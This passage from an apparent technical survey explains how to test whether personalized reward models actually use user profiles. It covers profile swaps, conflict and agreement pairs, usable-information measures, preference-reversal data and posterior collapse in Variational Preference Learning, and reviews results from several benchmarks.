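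Deleting the profile usually has a smaller maximum effect on accuracy than swapping it. Suppose 90 percent of users prefer A to B. Without a profile, the best guess is A, which is wrong for 10 percent of users. With a random donor's profile, a perfect model is wrong whenever the user and the donor disagree, which is 18 percent of the time. The accuracy gap between own and swapped profiles therefore includes both the benefit of the right profile and the harm from the wrong one. Romanova and colleagues tested a news classifier and found a 10.1-point gap between own and random histories. Harm from the wrong history, measured against the model trained without histories, made up 78 percent of that gap.

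The gap between accuracy with and without a profile also depends on how far the user's taste departs from the model's default. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses on behalf of five invented users, and tested whether a reward model could predict the choices. Without profiles, the reward model was right 78 percent of the time for one user and 31 percent for another, whose preferences mostly ran against its default. With profiles, it was right 92 and 82 percent of the time. Accuracy rose by about 50 points for the second user and 14 for the first, although the model still predicted the first user's choices better.

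### Conflict pairs and agreement pairs

If the tester knows what both users prefer, it is better to report results for conflict pairs and agreement pairs separately. A profile swap should reverse the model's choice on conflict pairs and leave it unchanged on agreement pairs, though the margin may still change if one user has a stronger preference than the other.

For example, a test might have 100 pairs, of which 20 are conflict pairs and 80 are agreement pairs. One model flips on 18 conflict pairs and 2 agreement pairs. Another flips on 4 conflict pairs and 16 agreement pairs. Both have a flip rate of 20 percent, but the first model responds to the difference between the users, while the second is equally likely to flip on either kind of pair.

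Conflict pairs also provide a known baseline. If the test includes both users' choices and there are no ties, a model that ignores profiles is exactly 50 percent accurate on these pairs, however well it judges general response quality.

*CoPL* (2025) made such a split on a dataset with two groups of users. The comparison methods, except for an idealized one called Oracle, performed poorly on the pairs where the groups disagreed, which suggests that they had mostly learned the shared preferences. CoPL's method came close to Oracle on those pairs and stayed accurate on the rest.

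The image study also tested its model on pairs where users' preferences conflicted. The model was right on 61.44 percent of these pairs for users in its training data and 55.23 percent for unseen users, against a baseline of about 50 percent. The result for unseen users is only modestly above the baseline, which an average over all pairs could have hidden.

### Scoring the output against the donor's choices

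A fall in accuracy after a swap shows that the replacement made the model worse at predicting the user, but not that the model switched to the donor's taste. To test that, the tester can score the output from the swapped run against the donor's own choices. A model that follows profiles should predict the donor about as well as it predicted the user before the swap.

Suppose a model predicts the user's choice correctly on 90 percent of conflict pairs when given the user's own profile. If its accuracy for the user falls to 50 percent after the swap, it predicts the donor's choice correctly on the other 50 percent, which is no better than a model without profiles. If its accuracy for the user falls to 10 percent, it predicts the donor's choice correctly on 90 percent of the pairs. Both drops are large, but only the second shows that the model followed the donor's profile.

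On conflict pairs, where the user and the donor chose different responses, accuracy against the user's choices and accuracy against the donor's choices must add up to 100 percent if there are no ties. Reporting the donor's accuracy there adds no new data, but it makes the direction of the change visible. Over a whole test set, a moderate drop in accuracy against the user's choices could mean that the model predicts preferences less well in general or that its predictions have shifted toward the donor's preferences. Accuracy against the donor's choices helps tell these apart.

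The main obstacle is that the donor must have judged the same pairs as the user. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that imitates individual annotators, again a judge and not a reward model. For one task, 21 annotators each judged 100 of 700 conversations. If every conversation went to three annotators, any two annotators would share only about ten on average, too few for a useful comparison between one user and one donor. With data like this, the tester can choose a donor separately for each pair from the people who judged it, then combine the results.

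Simulated users avoid the problem because the rules that generate their choices can give an answer for any pair. In their label-swapping test, Wang and colleagues used these answers to decide which cases to keep. After changing some labels in a history, they found every simulated user whose preferences fitted the new history, and kept the case only if all of those users preferred the opposite response on the test pair. Each flip they counted was therefore a change to the correct answer for the new history, so their flip rate is a form of donor-label check.

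### Log-likelihood and usable information

The change in log-likelihood is closely related to usable information, a measure of how much an input helps a particular type of model predict an output. Yilun Xu and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020. Unlike measures from ordinary information theory, it excludes information that this type of model can't extract, such as the contents of a message it can't decrypt.

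Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues extended it to single examples in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021). Applied to profiles, the usable information for one pair is

log₂ p(chosen response | prompt, responses, profile) − log₂ p₀(chosen response | prompt, responses)

Here p comes from a model trained with profiles and p₀ from a no-profile model of the same type. If the profile raises the probability of the chosen response from 0.5 to 0.8, the value is 0.68 bits. If it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.3, the value is −0.74 bits. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, a negative value means the model does better on that example by ignoring the input.

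Averaged over all pairs, this estimates how much information the profile adds to the prompt and responses. How often users disagree limits both this average and the accuracy gap. In the earlier example, where users split evenly on 20 of 100 pairs, even a perfect profile can add at most 1 bit on each disputed pair, or an average of 0.2 bits over all 100 pairs.

The two models must be trained separately. The change in log-likelihood after a swap or a deletion comes from a single trained model, so it can be large even if the right profile adds almost nothing.

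In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) applied the measure to preference data, though not to user profiles. They fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model, to predict which of two Reddit comments had more upvotes. The full text provided 0.117 bits. The difference in length alone provided 0.066 bits, and the text added 0.069 bits beyond that. The same calculation would measure what a profile adds beyond the prompt and responses.

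The two parts add up to slightly more than 0.117, perhaps because stating the length outright made it easier for the model to use. A short summary of a user could likewise provide more usable information than the long history it came from, even though the summary contains less information in total.

Zhang and colleagues treat anything below 0.01 bits as effectively zero, since estimates from finite data can be slightly too high or too low. A profile that provides less than that to one type of model may still be useful to a larger one. A tester can also average the values over conflict pairs alone to see whether the profile helps where it should. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cautions against calling this average the subset's usable information, because the models were trained on a different mix of examples.

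## What have published tests found when the profile is added, removed or scrambled?

A user profile can help a reward model with some kinds of choice but not others. *UXBench Pro* measured this on 800 response pairs from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant. Each pair is labelled with the response the user preferred and comes with a profile covering seven facets: feedback habits, age, device price, AI use, life stage, region and schooling. The profile doesn't include what kind of answer the user likes, so the reward model has to infer it.

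The model reads both responses together and estimates which is better. Its developers trained it on cases where a user had asked the assistant to try again, assuming the second response was better. It was 76.9 percent accurate without profiles and 81.9 percent with them. Ten human annotators averaged 82.7 percent.

The pairs fall into four groups of 200, according to why the preferred response was better:

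| What the preferred response did better | Without profile | With profile | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized the user's current state | 86.5% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Inferred an underlying need | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Matched the user's preferred style | 62.0% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| Respected a long-term preference | 78.5% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

With profiles, the model got 40 more pairs right, 28 in the style group and 12 in the long-term group. The style gain stays significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but the long-term gain does not.

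In the other two groups, the model was right on the same number of pairs with and without the profile (173 in one group and 161 in the other). The profile probably changed few of the model's choices, since it would be quite a coincidence for many changes to cancel out exactly in both groups. Some changes may still have cancelled out, and *UXBench Pro* doesn't report how many choices changed.

This pattern makes sense if the conversation itself usually shows what the user needs. For example, someone who writes that the suggested code crashed has told the model what to look for in the next response, even though the message may not show whether they like long explanations.

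Some of what the profile added may be information that a better model could have found in the conversation. The annotators who reviewed the benchmark saw the conversations and responses but not the profiles. If the same was true when *UXBench Pro* measured human accuracy, people reached 80.7 percent on style without a profile, while the model reached only 76 percent with one.

*UXBench Pro* ran the same comparison on 18 general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. These are not reward models, but their results were similar. Profiles raised overall accuracy for 17 of the 18. Across all 19 systems, including the reward model, profiles improved style accuracy in every case, by 10.7 points on average, but accuracy on underlying needs fell by an average of 1.9 points. Letting the judges reason for longer did not substitute for a profile, since three of the four tested this way became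 less accurate.

### Why a scrambled profile still had an effect

In a separate experiment, seven AI assistants answered 1,000 requests twice, once with the user's profile in the prompt and once without it. The reward model then compared each assistant's two answers. Its preference for answers written without the profile fell from 62.5 to 54.8 percent when it was given the true profile.

Giving the reward model a scrambled profile instead, one that no longer described the right person, removed 57 percent of the shift. The model still moved about 3.3 points towards the personalized answers, to roughly 59 percent. *UXBench Pro* concludes that the shift comes from the match between user and profile, not from the mere presence of profile text. That is consistent with the 57 percent that scrambling removed but doesn't explain the 43 percent that remained.

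Any profile may make the reward model give higher scores to answers that seem tailored to someone. Or the scrambled profiles may still have been partly right. *UXBench Pro* doesn't describe how it scrambled them, but some facet values are very common. For example, 65.6 percent of the users gave no feedback or only a little. If each user's feedback facet came from a randomly chosen user, at least a quarter of users would get their own value back.

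The 43 percent therefore doesn't isolate the effect of merely including profile text. Leftover matches would make it too high, but it could also be too low, because a wrong profile may count against an answer that an assistant tailored to the true one. Irrelevant text of the same length would have been a better control, since it can't match or contradict any user.

The share that depended on having the right profile also varied by type of user. It was 66 percent for users who often gave both positive and negative feedback, but 34 percent for users who gave almost none. The profile of someone who never clicks "like" or "dislike" contains little about their taste, which may explain why a scrambled one worked nearly as well.

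Even when given the true profile, the reward model preferred answers written without the profile in a small majority of comparisons. Length may be part of the reason. Six of the seven assistants tended to write shorter answers when they had a profile, and the more an assistant shortened its answers, the less the reward model favored them (a correlation of 0.96). An assistant can respond to a profile by writing shorter answers that serve the user worse.

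Results also varied widely between users. The personalized answers won 62.8 percent of comparisons for users who gave frequent, mixed feedback and 61.3 percent for those who gave mostly negative feedback, but only about 38 to 44 percent for everyone else. Users who gave little or no feedback made up about two thirds of the test, so the average mostly reflects their results.

Personalized answers won 50.2 percent of comparisons at the start of a conversation, 42.7 percent after one earlier turn and 39.6 percent after four or more. The profile and the conversation seem to contain overlapping information, as with the nurse who begins her prompts with "quick question". A test made up mostly of long conversations may therefore show only a small difference between having a profile and having none, even if the model uses profiles well when there is no earlier conversation.

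### Which parts of the profile matter

*UXBench Pro* also edited the profiles to find out what the reward model was responding to. Its placebo changed accuracy by 0.1 points, presumably compared with using no profile. If the comparison were with the true profile, the placebo would have done about as well as the true profile. The true profile would then have added nothing, which would contradict the five-point gain.

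Reversing all seven facets produced a change of 7.26 points overall and 17.36 points on style pairs. Changing only the user's expertise produced a 10.96-point change, while changing only the region had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the reward model uses the profile's contents, and that some facets affect it much more than others.

However, the figures are hard to compare directly with the 14-point gain on style. With 200 style pairs, accuracy can only change in steps of half a point, so a change of 17.36 points must come from a different number of pairs or from an average over several runs.

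A stricter test measured whether the model handled technical proficiency consistently with the profile. The change was −2.3 points on 258 pairs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). So the model's choices depended heavily on the user's stated expertise, but this test found no evidence that the model used this information correctly.

### When adding a profile lowers accuracy

In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the profiles that made general-purpose reward models less accurate each consisted of ten of the user's past questions, chosen for their similarity to the current question, and the user's explanations of them. These profiles were quite different from the ones in *UXBench Pro*.

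Ma and colleagues built the response pairs from a list of criteria for each user's question, such as covering how to talk to a supervisor about a problem at work. They had Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash write one response that met the criteria and one that avoided them. The response that met the criteria counts as the preferred one.

Without profiles, Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate judge of the pairs, scoring 72.4 percent on questions about art and entertainment, 75.9 percent on lifestyle and 75.5 percent on society. The best conventional reward model, a 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, scored between 66.0 and 75.0 percent.

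Ma and colleagues attribute these scores to the overlap between personal and general criteria. For example, most people would want advice about a difficult supervisor to include how to talk to that supervisor.

The responses also differ somewhat in general quality. Human raters scored the preferred responses 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. Ma and colleagues reasonably describe both as high, but the difference of about half a point could help a model identify the preferred response without a profile.

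Simple classifiers that saw only stylistic features, such as sentence length and the frequency of common function words, could pick the preferred response 61 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ma and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that style alone can't solve the benchmark, though it does help a little. The classifiers were also trained on the benchmark's own pairs, an advantage that the reward models didn't have.

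When Gemini 3 Flash received the true criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.78 and 99.09 percent, so the pairs have clear answers for a model that knows what the user wants. The criteria are the instructions that produced the responses, so a judge that has them only needs to check which response followed them. The result doesn't show that a model could infer the criteria from ten old questions, and the highest accuracy possible from that history alone could be far below 98 percent.

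Ma and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy with raw histories to a mismatch with the training data, which contained only prompts and responses. This mismatch could lower accuracy because a reward model learns to score a response by whether it answers the text before it. If that text contains ten old questions and one new one, the model may give a response a lower score for not answering the old ones.

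Ma and colleagues tried to fix this with a planner, a separate language model that predicts the user's criteria from the current question and the history. They then gave the reward models the predicted criteria instead of the history. This recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level without profiles. Nam and colleagues similarly give their reward model a written summary of the user.

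The planner's result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the user's history helped. The planner also reads the question, and it may have learned which criteria people usually have for questions of that kind. A profile swap would help separate the two explanations. If the planner predicts equally useful criteria from another user's history, the improvement comes mostly from the question.

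Ma and colleagues also trained reward models specifically for personalization, using five methods and two sizes of the language model Llama, and compared versions with and without a persona. The persona improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and topic with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but in only 5 of 15 with the 3-billion-parameter one.

The most accurate of these models, a standard Bradley-Terry model built on the smaller Llama, used no persona and scored 71.15 percent on lifestyle questions. Adding the persona lowered that to 68.55 percent. The version without the persona still received some user context from the dataset, so the comparison measures what a persona adds to that context, which could be less than what it would add without any.

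### How a model can respond to a profile and still use it badly

In *UXBench Pro*, adding profiles changed at least 61 of the choices made by one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but left it with only one fewer correct answer out of 800. It got 30 more style pairs right, but 23 fewer in the group about underlying needs, 7 fewer in the group about the user's current state and 1 fewer in the long-term group. Total accuracy alone would make it look as if the profile had no effect.

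A likely reason is that the model uses a general fact about the user where it doesn't apply. Suppose the night-shift nurse, who usually likes short answers, asks for a checklist for handing over a ward. Response A lists four items, and response B lists all fifteen that the next shift needs. She would prefer B in this case.

Suppose that without a profile, the reward model prefers B by 0.8, and that her profile always adds 1.4 to the shorter response's score. With the profile, the model prefers A, the shorter response, by 0.6 on both questions, which is correct for the basil question but incorrect for the ward question. If a test contained equal numbers of both kinds of question, adding the profile would reverse every choice without changing accuracy.

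The model may also make the opposite mistake and use a relevant profile in the wrong way, for example by giving higher scores to technical detail for heavy users of AI when most of them want a quick result. Both mistakes produce large changes in margins, so a tester needs separate accuracy figures for conflict pairs and agreement pairs to find them.

A model that ignores profiles needs training pairs in which the preferred response is hard to predict without the profile, like those used for JANUS RM 7B. If a model instead applies profiles too widely, it needs examples like the ward question, in which the request overrides the user's usual taste.

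### Personas and past choices in language models

Two other benchmarks tested profiles mainly on language models acting as judges. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* used real users from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, and from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries. The benchmark keeps only pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed, which removes many pairs where a model could predict the preferred answer from general quality.

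The method first uses a language model to generate possible explanations for a user's earlier choices, and keeps those that lead to correct predictions. It then creates a persona from these explanations and selects the most informative earlier choices. The judge receives the persona, the selected choices or both.

The judge built on Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate with the selected choices than with no information about the user, but less accurate with the persona alone. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 56.7 percent with no user information, 53.7 percent with the persona alone, 62.0 percent with the selected choices alone, and 62.0 percent with both. On PRISM, the corresponding figures were 54.4, 53.8, 57.8 and 57.0 percent.

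The margins of error are about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.2 points on PRISM, so the persona may have done no harm. But for this judge, the past choices seem to account for the whole gain. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with personas. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7 to 57.4 percent with the persona alone, and to 61.6 percent with the full method, which used persona-writing instructions developed with the larger model. The gain doesn't show that the judge used the user's choices, because Wang and colleagues found with their reversed labels that a model can benefit from past pairs while making little use of which response the user chose.

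*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 200 invented users and 8,298 pairs of responses. Nine people read each user's persona and judged which response suited that user better. Tao and colleagues then gave language models the persona, retrieved texts that might have interested the user, or nothing. The models did best on every task with the persona, and usually did no better with the retrieved texts than with nothing.

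One of their examples shows how retrieval can fail. A user from northeastern China asks what to eat after skiing, but the retrieved texts are about fat-loss diets and don't mention the cold region where the user lives or the food people eat there. Even a model that made full use of these texts could have inferred little about what the user wanted. Like the raw histories of Ma and colleagues, they reflect what the user has read or asked about rather than what the user likes in an answer.

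That three-way comparison covered chat and reasoning models, not reward models. Tao and colleagues also scored reward models on the same pairs with the persona included. The best reward model reached 79.0 percent accuracy, close to the best chat model's 80.0 percent. Without a matching score for reward models given no persona, we can't tell how much of their accuracy came from the persona.

Some of the models' accuracy probably didn't come from using the profile. Many of the easy pairs set a personalized response against a general one, and the preferred response was usually more verbose. A model could do well on these pairs by favoring long responses, or any response that seems written for a particular person. Tao and colleagues also trained small reward models on pairs in which the preferred response always came from a model that had the persona and the rejected response from one that did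 not. This could easily teach a reward model to favor tailored responses regardless of whom they suit. Pairing a response tailored to one user with a different user's persona would reveal this.

### Domain labels and written principles

Developers of reward models made similar comparisons before personalization became a common goal. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained on up to 2.4 million response pairs from fields such as dialogue, poetry, coding and mathematics. People want different things from a poem and a proof, so the developers put a different system message before the pairs from each field. They called this a conditional reward model.

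A version trained without these messages had an accuracy of 69.24 percent on SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments ranked by readers' votes, compared with 75.76 percent for the version trained with them. This 6.5-point gain is larger than the gain from user profiles in *UXBench Pro*.

However, this gain doesn't show that the model used the messages as descriptions of anyone's preferences. If every pair from one source has the same message, the message can serve as a label. The model can learn that one label goes with what Reddit readers vote for and another with correct code, without using the content of either message. Replacing the messages with "source 1" and "source 2" might have produced the same gain. Such labels also can't capture disagreement within a source, because all Reddit readers, for example, get the same one.

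Testing whether a model understands the text it is given requires new text that it wasn't trained on. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test with principles, which are short written instructions about what makes a response good, such as a preference for clear, concise language without jargon. They wrote 200 principles, trained a reward model on 150 and tested it on the other 50, so the model couldn't have memorized which responses went with the test principles.

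The reward model trained and tested with principles ranked 81.9 percent of response pairs correctly, compared with 67.4 percent for a version trained and tested without them. The 14.5-point gap widened to 24.4 points for coding prompts and narrowed to 8.8 for safety prompts, the largest and smallest gaps of any category. Qwen3-8B, the language model that Yu and colleagues started from, scored 71.3 percent when given the principles but none of their training, 3.9 points higher than the version trained and tested without principles.

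Even so, the version without principles scored well above chance, probably because ten different language models wrote the responses to each prompt, all trying to follow the same principle. Stronger language models tend to write better responses under any principle, so general quality predicts part of the ranking.

Principles are also the easiest kind of profile to use because they state what the model should reward, which the description of a working-age adult in a large city does not. The 14.5-point gap shows how much a reward model can gain from explicit instructions, and most descriptions of users would probably help it less.

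### The tests side by side

The table summarizes these experiments. "Retrained" means that the version without the profile had its own training run.

| Study | What replaced the profile | Retrained | Unseen users | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UXBench Pro* | Nothing | No | Not stated | Pairwise accuracy | 81.9% with profile, 76.9% without |
| *UXBench Pro* | Scrambled profile | No | Not stated | Preference for answers written without the profile | 57% of a 7.7-point shift disappeared |
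| *UXBench Pro* | All facets reversed | No | Not stated | Pairwise accuracy | Changed by 7.26 points |
| Ma and colleagues, general reward models | Nothing | No | Yes | Pairwise accuracy | Higher without the raw history |
| Ma and colleagues, personalized reward models | Same context without the persona, or nothing | Yes, for three of the five methods at least | Yes | Pairwise accuracy | Persona helped in 17 of 30 comparisons |
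| *SynthesizeMe!*, language-model judge | Nothing | No | Yes | Pairwise accuracy | 61.6% with persona and past choices, 53.7% without (Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena) |
| Tao and colleagues, language models | Retrieved texts, or nothing | No | Invented users | Pairwise accuracy | Best with persona; retrieved texts about the same as nothing |
| *InternLM2 Technical Report* | Nothing | Yes | Domains, not users | Pairwise accuracy | 75.76% with domain messages, 69.24% without (SHP) |
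| Yu and colleagues | Nothing | Yes | Unseen principles, not users | Pairwise accuracy | 81.9% with principles, 67.4% without |

Most of these experiments add or remove the profile. *UXBench Pro* is the only one that gives the model a profile with the wrong content, and also the only one with a placebo. No test in the table is identified as a derangement, uses a donor matched by topic, scores the model's choices against those of the person whose profile it received, or reports a flip rate.

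The rows that compare a profile with no profile can't rule out that any profile would have helped, perhaps by making the model favor responses that look tailored. Experiments by Romanova and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues used wrong histories and reversed choices, which shows that such tests are practical.

No row in the table combines retraining with a wrong profile. Apart from the one preference shift in *UXBench Pro*, the table therefore doesn't show how much of a gain depends on having the right person's profile.

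### Whether higher accuracy leads to better responses

A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs only weakly predicts how well it will improve a language model's responses. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) compared the accuracy of personalized reward models with the accuracy of the language models they guided, and found a Kendall's tau between 0.08 and 0.31. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

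If there are no ties, a tau of 0.08 means that the more accurate of two reward models also produces the better-performing language model 54 percent of the time, and a tau of 0.31 means that it does so about 66 percent of the time. Picking between the two at random would be right 50 percent of the time.

Ma and colleagues are more optimistic about their own benchmark, and call accuracy on it a faithful predictor of how well responses meet users' true criteria. They used six reward models both to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model and to train that language model. A judge that had each user's true criteria then scored the results. Accuracy on their benchmark predicted these scores better than accuracy on two earlier benchmarks did.

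But the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for training, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures are very uncertain because they come from only six reward models. The smallest InternLM2 reward model had the lowest accuracy of the six on all three topics, at 48.5 to 59.0 percent, yet it came second in both uses. The largest InternLM2 reward model came last in both, and training with it lowered the language model's average score from 0.136 to 0.077.

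The mismatch arises partly because a language model can produce responses quite unlike those in the test pairs, and training pushes it toward whatever the reward model scores highly. A reward model that ranks two ordinary responses correctly may still give its highest score to a strange one. Training can also lose much of the personalization in the scores, as happened with the product recommender that Li and colleagues studied.

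Other parts of the system can also dilute the profile's effect. *SyRuP* (2026) uses a small reward model to steer a language model's choice of each token (a word or part of a word). It compares a version that can't read the system message with two that can. The differences were clearest when the reward model alone steered the text, and they narrowed when a second signal, shared by all the versions, also steered it.

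A five-point accuracy gap therefore shows that a reward model's choices depend on the profile, but it is weak evidence of how much users would notice. A tester can check this by extending the profile swap. The language model writes two responses to the basil question, one while the reward model has the nurse's profile and one while the reward model has the engineer's. The nurse then reads both, without knowing which is which, and picks the one she prefers.

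## What happens when the profile says the opposite?

Suppose a tester scores the two answers about basil first with the profile of the nurse, who prefers the short one, and then with the profile of the engineer, who prefers the long one. A reward model that ignores profiles picks the same answer both times, so it is right for only one of the two users. The same is true of any conflict pair, so the model's accuracy on these pairs averages 50 percent and it never gets both choices right.

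A random swap gives a weaker signal than an opposite profile because most choices shouldn't change. If users disagree on 20 percent of pairs, even a perfect model changes its choice on only 200 out of 1,000. With opposite profiles, it should change all 1,000, so the tester needs fewer pairs and doesn't have to estimate how often users disagree.

### Getting both choices right

A stricter score counts a pair as correct only if the model makes the right choice under both profiles. A model that ignores profiles and a model that guesses at random each time both average 50 percent accuracy, but on the stricter score the first gets 0 percent and the second gets 25 percent.

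Average accuracy still limits how often a model can get both right. Let a be the average accuracy, b the share of pairs with both choices right and w the share with both wrong. Simple arithmetic gives

b − w = 2a − 1

so b lies between 2a − 1 and a. A model with 75 percent average accuracy might get both choices right on anything from 50 to 75 percent of pairs. At the lower end, it makes the same choice under both profiles on the other half of the pairs. At the upper end, it changes its choice on every pair, but in the wrong direction on a quarter of them. These faults need different repairs, and the average doesn't distinguish them.

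A model can also fail the stricter test even though it uses the profile, because its default preference for one answer may outweigh the profile's effect. The margins are therefore worth reporting too.

### How preference-reversal data is built

Real users seldom have exactly opposite preferences, so Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write opposing criteria. They started from about 42,000 prompts that had no explicitly correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two good responses, so that one response was clearly better under the first criterion and the other under the second.

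The criteria were not supposed to be direct opposites. If one was about conciseness, the other could be about accuracy, but not about detail. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion is the use of nutritional facts and historical data, and the other is discussion of the economic impact on the food industry. A reader could reasonably want both, but each response mainly provides one.

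GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a scenario for each criterion that should imply the criterion without stating it. For the pizza essay, one scenario is about a student in a nutrition class and the other about a student entering a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo then checked its own work and discarded weak examples, which left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common. The researchers judged 100 examples of each kind without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97 percent of the criteria labels and 95 percent of the scenario labels.

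The table shows average accuracy on the test pairs for several of the models. Mistral RM and UltraRM are conventional reward models. Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo are language models that the researchers prompted to score each response.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
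| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% for criteria, 50.0% for scenarios | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning on this data | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

These scores date from 2024, and newer models may do much better, but the scores are still useful for comparing kinds of context. Every model in the table did better with an explicit criterion than with a scenario that implied it. Mistral RM averaged 74.9 percent with scenarios, so it got both choices right on between about 50 and 75 percent of pairs.

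The exact share isn't available because Pitis and colleagues report only averages. They also probably tested each pair under just one of its two contexts. If they had used both, a conventional reward model without context would have scored exactly 50 percent, not 51.0 or 52.3. Testing one randomly chosen context gives a fair estimate of average accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often a model gets both contexts right.

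### What fine-tuning changed

The fine-tuned model was Mistral RM trained further on about 20,000 examples from the reversal data and 13,333 ordinary preference pairs with generic contexts, such as "Overall quality". It scored 96.2 percent on scenarios, so it must have got both choices right on at least about 92 percent of pairs. The same training raised the scenarios score of a smaller, 2-billion-parameter reward model from 65.5 to 90.9 percent.

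Part of this gain comes from the test pairs resembling the training pairs, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote both by the same process. Accuracy also rose on a separate, less familiar test that uses system messages as context, from 67.9 to 78.7 percent, but many more errors remained than on the first test.

About half of the improvement on both criteria and scenarios didn't require the reversal data. A version of Mistral RM trained on other preference data with contexts reached 93.1 percent on criteria and 86.1 percent on scenarios, although some of that data is similar in structure, pairing one prompt with several system messages. A version trained on what Pitis and colleagues call one-sided data, presumably with only one of each pair's two contexts, reached 97.8 and 92.9 percent. Training on both halves of a reversal therefore seems to help, though mainly when the context is implicit.

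The researchers also tried a context that should reverse almost every preference, because it asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher. A model that is normally 77 percent accurate should drop to about 23 percent if it follows this instruction completely. On human choices from Chatbot Arena, Mistral RM fell only from 77.6 to 64.8 percent. The fine-tuned version fell from 77.2 to 51.8 percent, so it still matched the original human choice about half the time. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct came closer to a full reversal, at 35.2 percent.

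Fine-tuning thus made the reward model more responsive to context, but its near-perfect record on reversals didn't carry over to this instruction. Both responses in the reversal data are good, so following the context there never means preferring a bad answer. It is debatable whether the weaker result here is a fault, since a developer might well want a reward model that doesn't favor low-quality answers even when the profile calls for them.

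### Later results on the same data

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used the reversal data to test a reward model with several scoring functions and a router, a small network that weights each function. The router learned to use contexts by training on 50 examples for each kind of criterion. The model reached 82.2 percent, compared with 65.9 percent for a single scoring function trained on the same response pairs without contexts.

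Most of that advantage disappeared when both versions learned their scoring functions from a much larger general collection of preferences. The single function then scored 80.0 percent and the routed model 81.1 percent. Shen and colleagues added the contexts to the test prompts, so the single function could probably use them too. Its low score in the first comparison may have come from training on contradictory preferences with nothing to explain them.

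None of these figures can be compared with the 98.5 percent above, because Shen and colleagues averaged over nine kinds of criterion, while the original data draws on forty. Using only some of the kinds can keep one half of a reversal and drop the other, in which case a model that ignores the context no longer has to score 50 percent.

### Inverting a user's past choices

If a reward model represents the user as a learned vector instead of a text profile, the equivalent test is to reverse the user's past choices and see whether the vector changes. Kim and Kim did this with Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the encoder-decoder method that Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024.

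The encoder gives each number in the vector a mean μ and a variance σ², and the method draws the vector z at random from that distribution. Training maximizes the following quantity, averaged over users:

E[log p(chosen over rejected | prompt, z)] − β × KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ N(0, I))

The left-hand term is the log-probability of the user's choices. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1 for every number in the vector. The weight β sets how much that distance counts. For a single number, the KL term is

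½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is zero only when μ is 0 and σ² is 1. The encoder can therefore escape the penalty by producing the standard normal distribution for every user. The vector is then random noise, and the decoder learns to score responses without it. Researchers call this posterior collapse, and had already seen it in variational autoencoders, the family of models on which VPL is based.

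Kim and Kim attribute the collapse to the decoder's ability to do well without the vector, noisy choices, and the difficulty of compressing long texts into a few numbers. The penalty's weight, β, can't be the whole explanation, because in their tests with two types of user and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, VPL collapsed when β was 3 × 10⁻⁷ but not when it was ten times larger.

The inversion test swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of each user's past pairs. In the *Pets* data, a user who had chosen the dog over the cat and the bird over the rabbit became one who had chosen the cat and the rabbit. The encoder processed both the original and inverted histories, and the differences between the resulting means and between the log variances were tracked throughout training.

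In a working run with the 3-billion-parameter model, the means for the real and inverted users moved apart and settled at opposite signs. For example, a number in the vector with a mean of 1.2 for the real user would have a mean of about −1.2 for the inverted one. The variances stayed almost the same. This makes sense if the mean represents the direction of the user's taste and the variance represents the encoder's uncertainty, since a history and its exact opposite are equally informative.

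In a collapsed run with an 8-billion-parameter model, both differences fell to zero. The encoder produced the same distribution for a user and for that user's exact opposite, so the vector could not have given the decoder information about which responses the user liked.

Kim and Kim also report that VPL with the 8-billion-parameter model was 75.33 percent accurate on *Pets*, compared with 60.74 percent for the same model with no user input. A fully collapsed encoder couldn't produce that 15-point gain, so the inversion test may have used a run with different settings from those behind the accuracy figures.

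The inverted users are also unlike anyone in the data. Inverting a whole *Pets* history creates someone who likes rabbits best and birds least. With more realistic data, it would create someone who prefers wrong answers to right ones. A gentler version would invert only the choices on which real users disagree. For *Pets*, that means swapping dog and cat, which turns one of the two types of user into the other.

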